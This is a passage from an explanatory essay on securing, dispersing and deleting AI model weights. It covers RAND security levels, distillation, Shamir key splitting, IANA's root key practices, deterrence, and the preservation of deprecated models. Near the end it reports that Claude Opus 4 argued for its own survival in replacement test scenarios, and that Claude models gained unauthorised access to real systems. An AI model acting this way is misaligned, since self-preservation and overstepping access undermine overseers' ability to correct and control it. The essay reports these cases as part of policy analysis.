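At SL5, RAND allows two ways of holding weights. The first is a network with no outside connection, which RAND expects developers to use for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. Several people must approve any data that leaves, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month. Any device used to carry data out must have capacity for at most a hundredth of the weights. Armed guards protect the area, and nobody may work on the system alone.

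A network like this can't serve the public, so RAND expects developers to serve them using specialised hardware based on the hardware security module. Banks and the organisations that certify websites already use such modules to protect cryptographic keys. The module performs calculations with the key but has no command for revealing it. RAND's version would hold a model's weights in a tamper-proof case and let users run or fine-tune the model without being able to read the weights.

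The difficulty is scale. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, while the 4-bit weights of Kimi K3 take up about 44 billion times as much space and need dozens of fast chips working together. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and left many questions open, including whether one module should be able to copy its weights to another. In May 2025, Thiergart still asked whether developers could continue to run models for users under SL5. RAND's later study of secure data centres was more optimistic, but it dealt with purpose-built facilities with restricted uses.

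*AI Security Priorities* proposes a similar device called a secure weight module. An ordinary trusted execution environment relies on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights. The module would be fixed hardware with a short list of permitted operations and no operating system or drivers. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that such a simple design behaves as intended, which is probably impractical for a modern general-purpose chip.

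Before anyone can build the module, researchers have to work out which operations it can safely permit. Even ordinary answers reveal a little about the weights, and an attacker could ask a great many questions. Possible defences include returning less detailed results, adding a little random noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Cryptographers spent decades learning how to guarantee that using a key doesn't reveal it, and *AI Security Priorities* notes that nothing comparable exists for AI models.

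If a fire destroyed every copy of a model except those in a thousand sealed modules elsewhere, the developer could still serve customers and might be able to fine-tune the model. But it couldn't read the weights to study them, move them to new hardware or make another backup, so the model would be lost once the modules wore out. The developer may be unable to transfer weights out of a sealed module the way a gunner moves surviving shells to another magazine. A developer that uses these modules should therefore keep a separate backup in an isolated network.

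### Capability that leaves with the answers

These measures protect the file, but a rival can still use distillation to copy some of a model's ability from its answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

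In a joint advisory published on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The companies allegedly did this over millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The requests went through the American developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers. The agencies don't describe this as weight theft, and the extraction would not have required it.

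The agencies accuse Moonshot, among other things, of using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, anyone can now download a model with some of Fable 5's abilities, even though Anthropic keeps Fable 5's weights secret. Guarding Anthropic's copies of those weights more closely would not have prevented this.

The advisory's timeline is questionable. It lists GPT-5 among the models from which DeepSeek took data by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. The advisory isn't the only basis for the general accusation. OpenAI and Anthropic had both complained of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"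 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), though both have a commercial interest in the matter.

A limit on outgoing data strict enough to protect the weights would not stop distillation. Five billion tokens of text take up about 20 gigabytes, or 1.4% of the size of Kimi K3's 4-bit weights. Even the strict SL4 example, which allows 70 gigabytes a year, would let that much out. RAND also warns that its sealed modules would not prevent people from abusing a service they are allowed to use.

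The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with cloud providers and one another. A dormant backup needs none of these measures because it doesn't answer questions.

Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said in April that distilled models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios. If they do, a theft of weights would do less additional harm, and the case against keeping another copy is a little weaker. But the stolen weights would also include abilities that the developer blocks in its public service and that a distiller might never see.

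## Splitting the key so that no single site is enough

If a developer encrypts the weights and splits the decryption key between sites, a thief who robs one site gets nothing usable. This restores the advantage gunners had when the capture of one store yielded little.

### Why plain pieces are not enough

An owner who cuts the file itself into pieces, as described earlier, needs every piece to use it, and a single piece may still be useful to a thief.

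Cutting up the key has the same faults. Suppose a developer cuts a 256-bit key into four pieces of 64 bits. A thief with no pieces faces 2^256 possible keys, far too many to try. A thief with three pieces faces only 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, which a well-funded attacker could work through. LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* calls a method insecure if an attacker gains more information with each share. In a secure method, the shares reveal nothing about the key until the attacker has enough of them to recover all of it.

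### Shamir's threshold scheme

In 1979, Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented threshold schemes, which split a secret into n shares so that any k of them restore it and fewer than k reveal nothing.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks they need 462 locks, because each possible group of five must lack the key to a different lock, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme uses school algebra instead of locks.

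The simplest case uses a straight line, since two points fix a line but one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 7, and the developer wants three shares, any two of which will restore it. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and gets

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The shares are the values at 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
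- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

The secret is the line's value at 0. Someone with the first two shares knows that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a fall of 8, which is the same as a rise of 3 modulo 11. The value one step before 10 is therefore 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third shares also show a rise of 3 per step, so the value two steps before 2 is 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The first and third shares also give 7.

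Someone with only the first share knows that the secret plus the slope makes 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Exactly one slope fits each secret, and the developer chose the slope at random, so every secret is as likely as it was before, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

In ordinary arithmetic with a positive slope, someone holding a share of 10 could rule out every secret above 9. The randomly chosen slope must also be allowed to be zero, or that person could rule out 10 as the secret.

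To require any three shares, the developer uses a parabola instead of a line, and each further increase in k adds another random term. For a real key, the developer replaces 11 with a prime number larger than any possible key. Each share is then about as long as the key, roughly 32 bytes, and fits on a smartcard or a slip of paper.

### Rabin's dispersal saves space but not secrecy

In 1989 the computer scientist Michael Rabin published a file-dispersal method that uses closely related mathematics for a different purpose. Suppose the file consists of two numbers, 7 and 3. The owner can use both to define the same line as before and store the values 10, 2 and 5 at three sites. Any two pieces restore the whole file, and each piece is half the file's size.

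The saving comes from using the slope to carry data. In Shamir's scheme the 3 was random and existed only to hide the 7. In the dispersed file nothing is random, so anyone holding the 10 knows that the two numbers add up to 10. A thief who can guess the first number can work out the second. Dispersal therefore protects a file against loss but doesn't by itself keep it secret.

Engineers already use this kind of mathematics to protect stored data. *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* points out that Shamir's scheme is closely related to a family of error-correcting codes, and that the methods for decoding those codes can extend the scheme. Spare shares can expose a false one. If somebody changes the third share from 5 to 6, the three points no longer lie on a line. With only two shares, a false one produces a wrong key, and there is no warning until the file fails to decrypt.

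For the 5.6-terabyte version of Kimi K3, three dispersed pieces would take up 8.4 terabytes in total, compared with 16.8 for three complete copies. At the storage price used earlier, that saves $210 a month, which hardly justifies fetching two pieces before every restoration. Applying Shamir's scheme to the whole file would be worse, because each share would be as large as the file and the owner would still need two.

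### Encrypted copies and a divided key

The practical arrangement is to share only the key. The procedure for a backup has five steps:

1. A protected machine generates a random 256-bit key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The developer sends a complete encrypted copy to each of several sites.
3. The machine divides the key into shares and gives each to a different holder.
4. The machine erases the key.
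5. To restore the model, enough holders bring their shares to a protected machine, which rebuilds the key and decrypts one of the copies.

Shamir had this use in mind. He observed that keeping a key in one well-guarded place is the most secure choice but very unreliable, since a breakdown, a sudden death or sabotage could make the data inaccessible. Storing copies of the key in several places fixes that but increases the danger of a breach. A developer faces the same trade-off with copies of the weights.

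He suggested setting the number of shares at one less than twice the threshold, for example five shares with a threshold of three. The owner can then lose any two shares and still recover the key from the other three, but thieves who have seen only two of those three can't rebuild it.

### What dividing the key does to the odds

Suppose each site holds an encrypted copy and one share, and treat the sites as before, with an independent 5% chance of destruction (p) and a 2% chance of theft (q). With three shares and a threshold of two, the developer loses the model if at least two sites are destroyed. The chance of this is

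3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.73%

A thief has to rob at least two sites, and the same formula with q in place of p gives 0.12%.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the model | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One readable copy | 5% | 2% |
| Three readable copies | 0.0125% | 5.9% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| Five shares, any two needed | 0.003% | 0.38% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.008% |
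| Five shares, any four needed | 2.3% | 0.00008% |

Requiring two shares of three, or three of five, makes both theft and loss of the model much less likely than keeping a single readable copy. Compared with keeping three readable copies, requiring two shares of three makes theft about 50 times less likely but loss 58 times more likely. The developer should still prefer the shares unless losing the model would be more than about 8 times as bad as having it stolen. With three of five, the loss would have to be about 57 times as bad.

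The protection is still not quite what the gunners had, because a developer with one surviving share out of three can't recover anything.

#### What the figures assume

The encrypted file has to survive as well as the key. In this layout, any two surviving sites each have a copy of the file. If the developer divided the key among three holders but kept the only encrypted file in one building, the chance of losing the model would be 5.7%, higher than with a single readable copy.

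Keeping the shares away from the data centres is better still. Suppose three data centres hold the encrypted file and three people elsewhere hold the shares, with the same risks for each. The chance of loss rises only slightly, to 0.74%. But a thief now needs two shares and a copy of the file, and if these thefts are independent, the chance of a successful theft falls from 0.12% to 0.007%.

Common causes raise these figures by a larger factor than any others so far, because these figures are so small. If a tenth of each holder's 2% risk of theft comes from something that exposes every share at once, such as a password manager that all five holders use, the chance of theft when three of five shares are needed rises from 0.008% to 0.21%.

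The table also covers only backups. Dividing their key does nothing to protect the readable weights at the sites that serve customers.

### The internet's root signing key

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) has divided a key in this way for years and publishes its procedures. PTI carries out the IANA function and is an affiliate of ICANN, which coordinates internet names. The key belongs to the root of the domain name system (DNS) and is the single key that starts the chain of digital signatures software uses to detect forged DNS answers. PTI keeps the private part of the key and uses it to sign working keys, which the American company Verisign then uses to sign the root's records.

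PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires more than one facility with comparable security, so that the work can continue after a disaster. The two facilities are in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Branscombe's *Key change* (2026) shows the August 2026 signing ceremony in El Segundo.

At each site the key stays inside hardware security modules. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers to activate a module. The officers must come from organisations unconnected with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. They hold metal keys, not shares of the signing key. The metal keys open safe deposit boxes at the site, which contain the cards that activate the module. IANA sets the PIN on every smartcard to 11223344 and publishes it in the policy, so the protection comes from the boxes and the people around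 them.

Besides the three officers, an administrator and a witness have to open the safe room together, and two safe controllers have to open the safes. That makes at least seven people.

#### The backups

The backups are closer to the arrangement for weights. Each site has two encrypted backups of the signing key, on smartcards or backup modules. A second key protects these backups, and IANA divides this second key into seven shares, any five of which can restore it. Outsiders hold the shares, and no person or organisation may hold the complete key.

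| Task | Who has to take part | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Sign with the root key | 3 of 7 crypto officers, plus at least four staff | Staff drill open the deposit boxes, on film |
| Rebuild the root key from a backup | 5 of 7 share holders, plus staff who can reach the backup | Staff generate a new root key |

The last column comes from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025). It shows that someone with a drill can defeat the officers' threshold, which relies on locks and rules, but not the share holders' threshold, which relies on mathematics.

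IANA also keeps backups and modules in sealed, numbered, tamper-evident bags. Anyone who wants to read a card has to open its bag, and the next inspection will show it. The owner can therefore notice a theft, as a storeman can by counting shells.

#### A key that its owner can replace

If every module and backup failed, IANA would generate a new root key and publish it. This would be disruptive, because computers all over the world would have to be updated to trust the new key. The most recent planned change took two and a half years. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the new key was generated in April 2024, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* dates its first publication to January 2025. The key began signing on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch went as planned, although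 ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems.

A developer that loses the key to its only backups has to pay for a new training run, because generating another key won't recover them. It should therefore worry more about lost shares than IANA does, and might choose a lower threshold. With the invented risks used here, requiring five of the seven shares gives a 0.38% chance of losing the key and almost no chance of theft, while requiring three gives a 0.0006% chance of loss and a 0.026% chance of theft.

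### The costs of a divided key

#### Slow access

IANA requires its staff to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. That is fast enough because they normally need only four ceremonies a year, and at each one they sign enough working keys for three months. A developer whose servers decrypt the weights at every restart could not summon several people each time. Serving copies therefore need their own keys, which automatic systems can release, and the divided key is suitable only for backups that the developer hopes never to open.

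Even four meetings a year can be hard to arrange. ICANN says the COVID-19 pandemic temporarily forced people to attend the ceremonies remotely. IANA signed nine months' worth of keys at once in April 2020 and again in February 2021. It now lets officers send their metal keys ahead by courier in sealed packaging.

Signing in advance got IANA through the pandemic without frequent meetings. A developer can't prepare a model's answers in advance, so if the model's other copies were gone, the service would stay down until enough holders could meet. The developer could reduce the delay by choosing holders who live in different places but can each reach a secure terminal nearby, though each terminal would be another place to protect.

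#### Lost and stolen shares

Shares can be lost when their holders misplace them, retire or die. Every year IANA makes each holder prove that they still have their share, and it requires written procedures for the loss of two or more. Five of the seven shares are needed, so losing two leaves none to spare. In April 2024 IANA replaced two of the seven holders and issued new cards.

With three shares and a threshold of two, the 0.73% annual chance of losing the key falls to about 0.03% if the developer notices every lost share and replaces it within a week. But a yearly check could leave a loss undiscovered for months, so a developer with only one share to spare should check more often.

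Stolen shares are a slower danger, because a thief who gets one this year can wait for another. With a threshold of two out of three, the chance that a thief has collected two shares rises to 2.6% over five years. Shamir's remedy is to issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a new line through it. For example, the developer could keep the secret at 7 but change the slope from 3 to 5, which makes the new shares 1, 6 and 0. A thief who combines the old first share, 10, with the new second share, 6, gets 3 instead of 7. If the developer renews the shares every year, the five-year risk falls to 0.6%. The holders must destroy their old shares, because any two of those still restore the key.

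#### Collusion and vetoes

A threshold scheme cannot stop k holders who agree to steal the key. PTI designed its combinations of people so that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million, assuming 5% of trusted people are dishonest.

The officers alone would fall well short of that, since the chance that at least three out of seven are dishonest is 0.38%. There are two safe controllers for each of two posts, and the conspirators need one from each pair, which reduces the chance to about one in 28,000. They also need an administrator and a witness. If there is only one candidate for each role, the chance drops to about one in 11 million, but it rises if the conspirators have more people to approach.

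This kind of calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others'. A government that can threaten people or give them legal orders might obtain several shares at once, and so might a chief executive whose own employees hold all of them. IANA's insistence on outsiders from separate organisations protects better against the executive than against the government. A developer could choose holders in different countries, but its own government might object.

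Holders can also block access by refusing to cooperate. With n shares and a threshold of k, this takes n − k + 1 holders, which is three people in both a three-of-five and a five-of-seven scheme. Shamir saw this as useful for groups whose members distrust one another, because a large enough minority can prevent an abuse. But during a boardroom dispute, the same power could keep a company from restoring its own model.

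He also showed how to give some people more influence by giving them more shares. In a company that needs three shares to sign a cheque, the president could hold three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. This would be convenient for a developer's backup key, but a thief could then recover the key by stealing only the president's shares.

### RAND's rule against recovering keys

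RAND's SL5 rule against any alternative way to recover a lost key makes sense when defending against the most capable states, because an attacker who can't steal a key may be able to persuade or bribe the people who replace lost ones.

A threshold scheme seems compatible with this rule if the shares are the only way to obtain the key. The spare shares allow for some losses without creating another way to obtain it. A complete copy of the key in the chairman's safe, for use if the holders fail, would break the rule. A procedure like IANA's for drilling open the boxes presumably would too.

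The rule puts secrecy ahead of survival, which seems right when the key is already unlikely to be lost. If any three of five holders can rebuild the key, a fallback could remove at most the remaining 0.12% annual chance of losing it. If loss and theft are equally bad, the fallback is worthwhile only if thieves would successfully abuse it less than about once in 860 years. If theft is ten times as bad, the limit is about once in 8,600 years. Few procedures that depend on people are that safe, so a developer with five reliable holders probably gains little from a fallback. A developer that keeps its key with one person gains much more, but it would do better to divide the key.

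### When the key comes back together

Splitting the key protects the weights only while the key stays split. When holders combine their shares on an ordinary server, anyone who controls that server can copy the key. Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of terabytes of weights, but they don't protect a 32-byte key, which would take about a third of a second to send at RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour.

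The machine that first splits the key also briefly holds all of it. IANA therefore generates the key to its backups inside a hardware security module, which exports it only as shares. A developer could do the same and have the module rebuild the key and release it only to approved, protected machines. But once ordinary accelerators load the decrypted weights, those weights are as exposed as any other serving copy.

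A stolen key opens every file encrypted with it, including any that a thief took years earlier. Gianini, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a stolen encrypted copy as a latent risk for this reason in *After Theft*, a paper mainly about quantum data. They explain that the owner of ordinary files can respond by decrypting a trusted copy and then destroying the key before the thief obtains it. The owner would then encrypt the weights again with a new key.

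If the old key exists only as shares, the holders have to destroy enough of them that the rest can't restore it. If any three of five shares restore the key, they have to destroy at least three, and the developer has to trust that nobody kept a duplicate. Renewing the shares isn't enough, because the new ones still restore the old key. The developer may also never learn of the theft, so changing the key on a fixed schedule would be safer than waiting for evidence.

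## Who benefits when the weights cannot be destroyed

Just as a developer can't be sure that nobody kept a duplicate of an old key share, people outside the company who want a model destroyed can't be sure that every copy of the weights is gone. The argument's fifth premise is that the stock's survival is desirable. When an AI model is dangerous, even a company and its own government may disagree about whether it should survive.

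### What each party wants

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find, and that this didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

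The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 was available again worldwide by the next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

A developer wants its model to survive because it paid for the training and depends on the income. Its customers care much more about the service than the file, so another model may suit them just as well. A government may want the model to survive a foreign attack, especially if its own agencies use it, but may also want the power to switch it off. A rival state would like a copy, but if it can't get one, it may prefer that nobody has the model. The public includes people who use the model and people whom a criminal or a hostile army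 could harm with it.

The disagreement over destroying models is about those that could help someone cause a disaster or build a more dangerous successor, since hardly anyone wants an ordinary model destroyed.

The dispute in June was about access. Because Anthropic still had the weights, it could restore the service within 19 days. If the government had made it delete every copy and then changed its mind, Anthropic would have needed another training run.

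### Why deletion is hard to prove

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 quickly because its customers used it through online services and didn't hold the weights. Even then, a developer may need other companies to cooperate in the withdrawal. *Model deprecations*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, notes that Amazon Bedrock and a Google service set their own retirement dates for Claude models.

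Moonshot can't withdraw Kimi K3, because anyone could download the weights. Much of the industry accepts this for at least some models. In July 2026, 25 companies signed a letter defending open weights, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed within days. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, identified Anthropic as the only major AI developer that had not signed.

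Deleting an unpublished model is also hard. In *The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Training produces many copies because developers run the model on many chips at once and save many versions along the way. Even with tamper-proof records of this process, someone might reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off, and the developer could do this far more easily than an outsider. Someone may also have moved a copy elsewhere before monitoring began.

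An inspector can walk into a magazine, count the shells and watch soldiers carry them out. An officer could hide some elsewhere, but hiding enough to matter takes a building, trucks and people who might talk. A few hidden shells provide only a few shots, whereas one hidden copy of Kimi K3 fits on a portable drive and can be duplicated to replace all the copies that the inspectors destroyed.

A search that finds nothing is less reassuring for weights than for ammunition, because a drive is easier to hide. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 30% chance that the other side has hidden something. If inspectors would find a hidden ammunition dump 95% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers this chance to about 2%. If they would find a hidden drive only half the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. These figures are invented, and inspectors may find a drive that fits in a pocket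 less than half the time.

Dispersal makes the search harder still. If inspectors have an independent 95% chance of finding each copy, their chance of finding every copy is about 90% with two copies but only about 60% with ten.

### Confining the weights so that others can watch them

Barnett argues that if nobody can prove a dangerous model is gone, governments have to monitor the computers that could run it. This is a much bigger job than monitoring training, because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Barnett concludes that it would cost far less to avoid training such a model in the first place.

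*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes confining weights to a few sites to make it manageable for governments to control how a model is used. To do that, they must know about every running copy and ensure that the agreed oversight applies to each one. If the weights can't leave a known data centre, governments will know about every copy that is running. The oversight might be software that screens every request and answer for forbidden uses, such as weapons design.

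The main difficulty is that the country hosting the data centre has the best opportunity to cheat. Security normally protects a company from outsiders, but here the guards, engineers and their government might all want to sneak a copy past the inspectors. The proposal therefore needs security that also works against insiders, probably with foreign experts and continuous checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates its feasibility as medium and estimates that it needs one to five years of development. It may also be hard to check that the screening software is actually running, because current chips may not withstand tampering by a state.

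An alternative is to put nearly all the world's AI chips under controls that stop them from running unapproved models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as possible but very difficult if running the model takes more than about 64 advanced chips, and probably infeasible if consumer hardware is enough. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which puts a model like that near that threshold. Engineers also keep finding ways to run models on less hardware.

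Both approaches rely on counting chips, which are physical objects. Inspectors can record how many a data centre holds and install cameras to check that none leave. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. The precedent fits chips better than it fits weights.

Confinement allows a small number of sites, which is enough for the two or three copies that give most of the protection against loss. But it would be hard to maintain across ten serving sites in several countries, each with a host that might cheat.

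### The argument from deterrence

Some people think it is useful for AI projects to be easy to destroy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a standoff they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument that a great power would fear for its survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. It would therefore use hacking or physical strikes against the rival's data centres or power supplies to stop the project. If both sides expect this, the argument goes, neither gains by racing ahead.

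*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how attacks could escalate from cyberattacks to corrupting models, and then to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. It adds that the standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

MAIM reverses the gunners' rule because it requires each side to remain vulnerable. Its proponents recommend building data centres in rural areas, where a rival could strike them without killing civilians, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

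#### What a surviving copy changes

How much a backup weakens the threat depends on when the strike comes and how much hardware is left. Suppose a training run takes three months, and a strike destroys the data centre either two months into the run or just after it ends. The developer either has a spare data centre or needs a year to build a replacement. The table shows how long it takes to get a working model after the strike, assuming the developer still has its code and data.

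| When the strike comes | Replacement data centre | Without a surviving copy | With a surviving copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months into training | A year away | 15 months | 13 months |
| Two months into training | Ready at once | 3 months | 1 month |
| Just after training | A year away | 15 months | Days, on a small scale |
| Just after training | Ready at once | 3 months | Days |

If the strike comes during training and there is no spare data centre, the loss of hardware causes most of the delay, and a backup saves only the two months of work already done. A backup matters much more once the model is finished, because the developer then needs only enough chips to run the model. If a strike destroyed 99,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, the other 1,000 could still run 15 copies of the model, at 64 chips each, compared with about 1,560 before. That would be far too few for a public service,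 but might be enough for a military research team.

A state that knows its rival keeps good backups has a reason to strike early, while the model is still in training. The state also knows least then about how capable the model will be, so it is more likely to attack a project that posed no threat.

Backups also help against quieter sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. A developer with clean earlier versions can return to one and lose only the work done since. But the options left to a determined rival are more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of ballistic attack and become dangerously unstable.

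#### Whether the threat is real

Critics doubt that MAIM would work even if no one kept backups. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that it is harder to see what a rival is doing than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Secret backups would make this worse, since a satellite can photograph a data centre but not a drive in a safe.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the theory in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three argues that the basic threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) are also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

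AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the theory, arguing that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they would need little encouragement to do the same with AI. Rehman and his colleagues had objected that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", and the article replies that a state facing a rival's bid for superintelligence would be defending itself. This is a reason to expect states to attempt sabotage, but it doesn't show that they would succeed.

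Iran's strikes in the Gulf show that a state will attack commercial data centres with ordinary weapons, but those sites were close to Iran and in countries without nuclear weapons. Disabling enough data centres in the United States or China would take a much larger attack on a nuclear power, so the Gulf strikes are only partial evidence against the critics.

Backups can do little to weaken deterrence if the critics are right that there is little of it. But if the critics are wrong, backups create a risk that a developer is unlikely to consider, because it would fall on everyone whom a failed standoff put in danger.

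### Reasons to keep a model

A model can be worth keeping even when nobody uses it any more. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

The company has promised to store the weights, not to keep the models running. It hasn't specified how many copies it will keep, or where, and it makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. The promise wouldn't cover an experimental model that only a few employees tried.

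Anthropic gave four reasons for worrying about the retirement of old models. Some users prefer them, and researchers want to compare them with newer ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and misbehaved when the scenario left it no acceptable way to avoid being replaced. Anthropic hopes models will be less inclined to behave this way if retirement is less final. The fourth reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

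The company has since gone further for one model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to programmers on request. It did not promise to do the same for every model. By late November 2026 Anthropic had also retired Opus 4, and its documentation still included the commitment to preserve weights and the hope of making past models publicly available again at some point.

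Storing the files is cheap, but Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in line with their number.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise but pointed out that the models' fate still depends on the company's. He suggested arranging for someone else to look after the weights if Anthropic closes, until it is safe to release them. This would protect the weights if the company went bankrupt, which spreading them across several vaults under one owner would not.

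Others consider storage inadequate. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to retirement itself. Newer ones object less, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. What a model writes about its own retirement is weak evidence of what it wants, if it wants anything. Anthropic warns that the context of interviews with models about their retirement can bias the answers.

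Investigators may need an old model too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review with METR. Investigators can learn what a model did from logs, but they need the model itself to test why it did so or whether it would do it again, so the models with the most worrying records are among the most useful to keep.

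### Whether a few sealed copies would satisfy everyone

Most of these reasons require only a copy that someone can open when necessary, not a model in daily use. A developer could remove a dangerous model from every server and keep two or three encrypted backups offline.

This might satisfy inspectors, at least for the copies they know about. Nobody uses a dormant copy, so inspectors would have no activity to monitor. They could seal each drive in a numbered, tamper-evident bag, as IANA does with its smartcards, and return regularly to check the seals. Declared copies would then be nearly as easy to count as shells, but secret copies would be no easier to find.

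A rival might still worry about how fast the owner could bring the model back. A government that expelled the inspectors could load a backup onto suitable chips within hours if it had the key. Dividing the key among holders in several countries would make this harder.

Compromise should be easiest for old models. Rivals have little to fear from models that newer ones have long overtaken, and these are the models that researchers and devoted users most want preserved. Compromise is hardest for the latest version of an unfinished frontier model, because its developer has the strongest reason to back it up and a state that relies on sabotage for its security has the strongest reason to object. Keeping the backup dormant doesn't help much, since its purpose is to let the project recover.

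People who think a model is too dangerous to exist will consider even one sealed copy too many. Once every copy is deleted, nobody can steal the model, and no later government or chief executive can decide to use it. A developer could object that deletion would win it little trust, because rivals can't verify the deletion and would have to keep watching its chips anyway. That is a good reason not to expect much from deletion in a negotiation, but the protection against theft and later use doesn't depend on anyone believing the copies are gone. If the danger is great enough, the owner should delete every copy for that protection alone.
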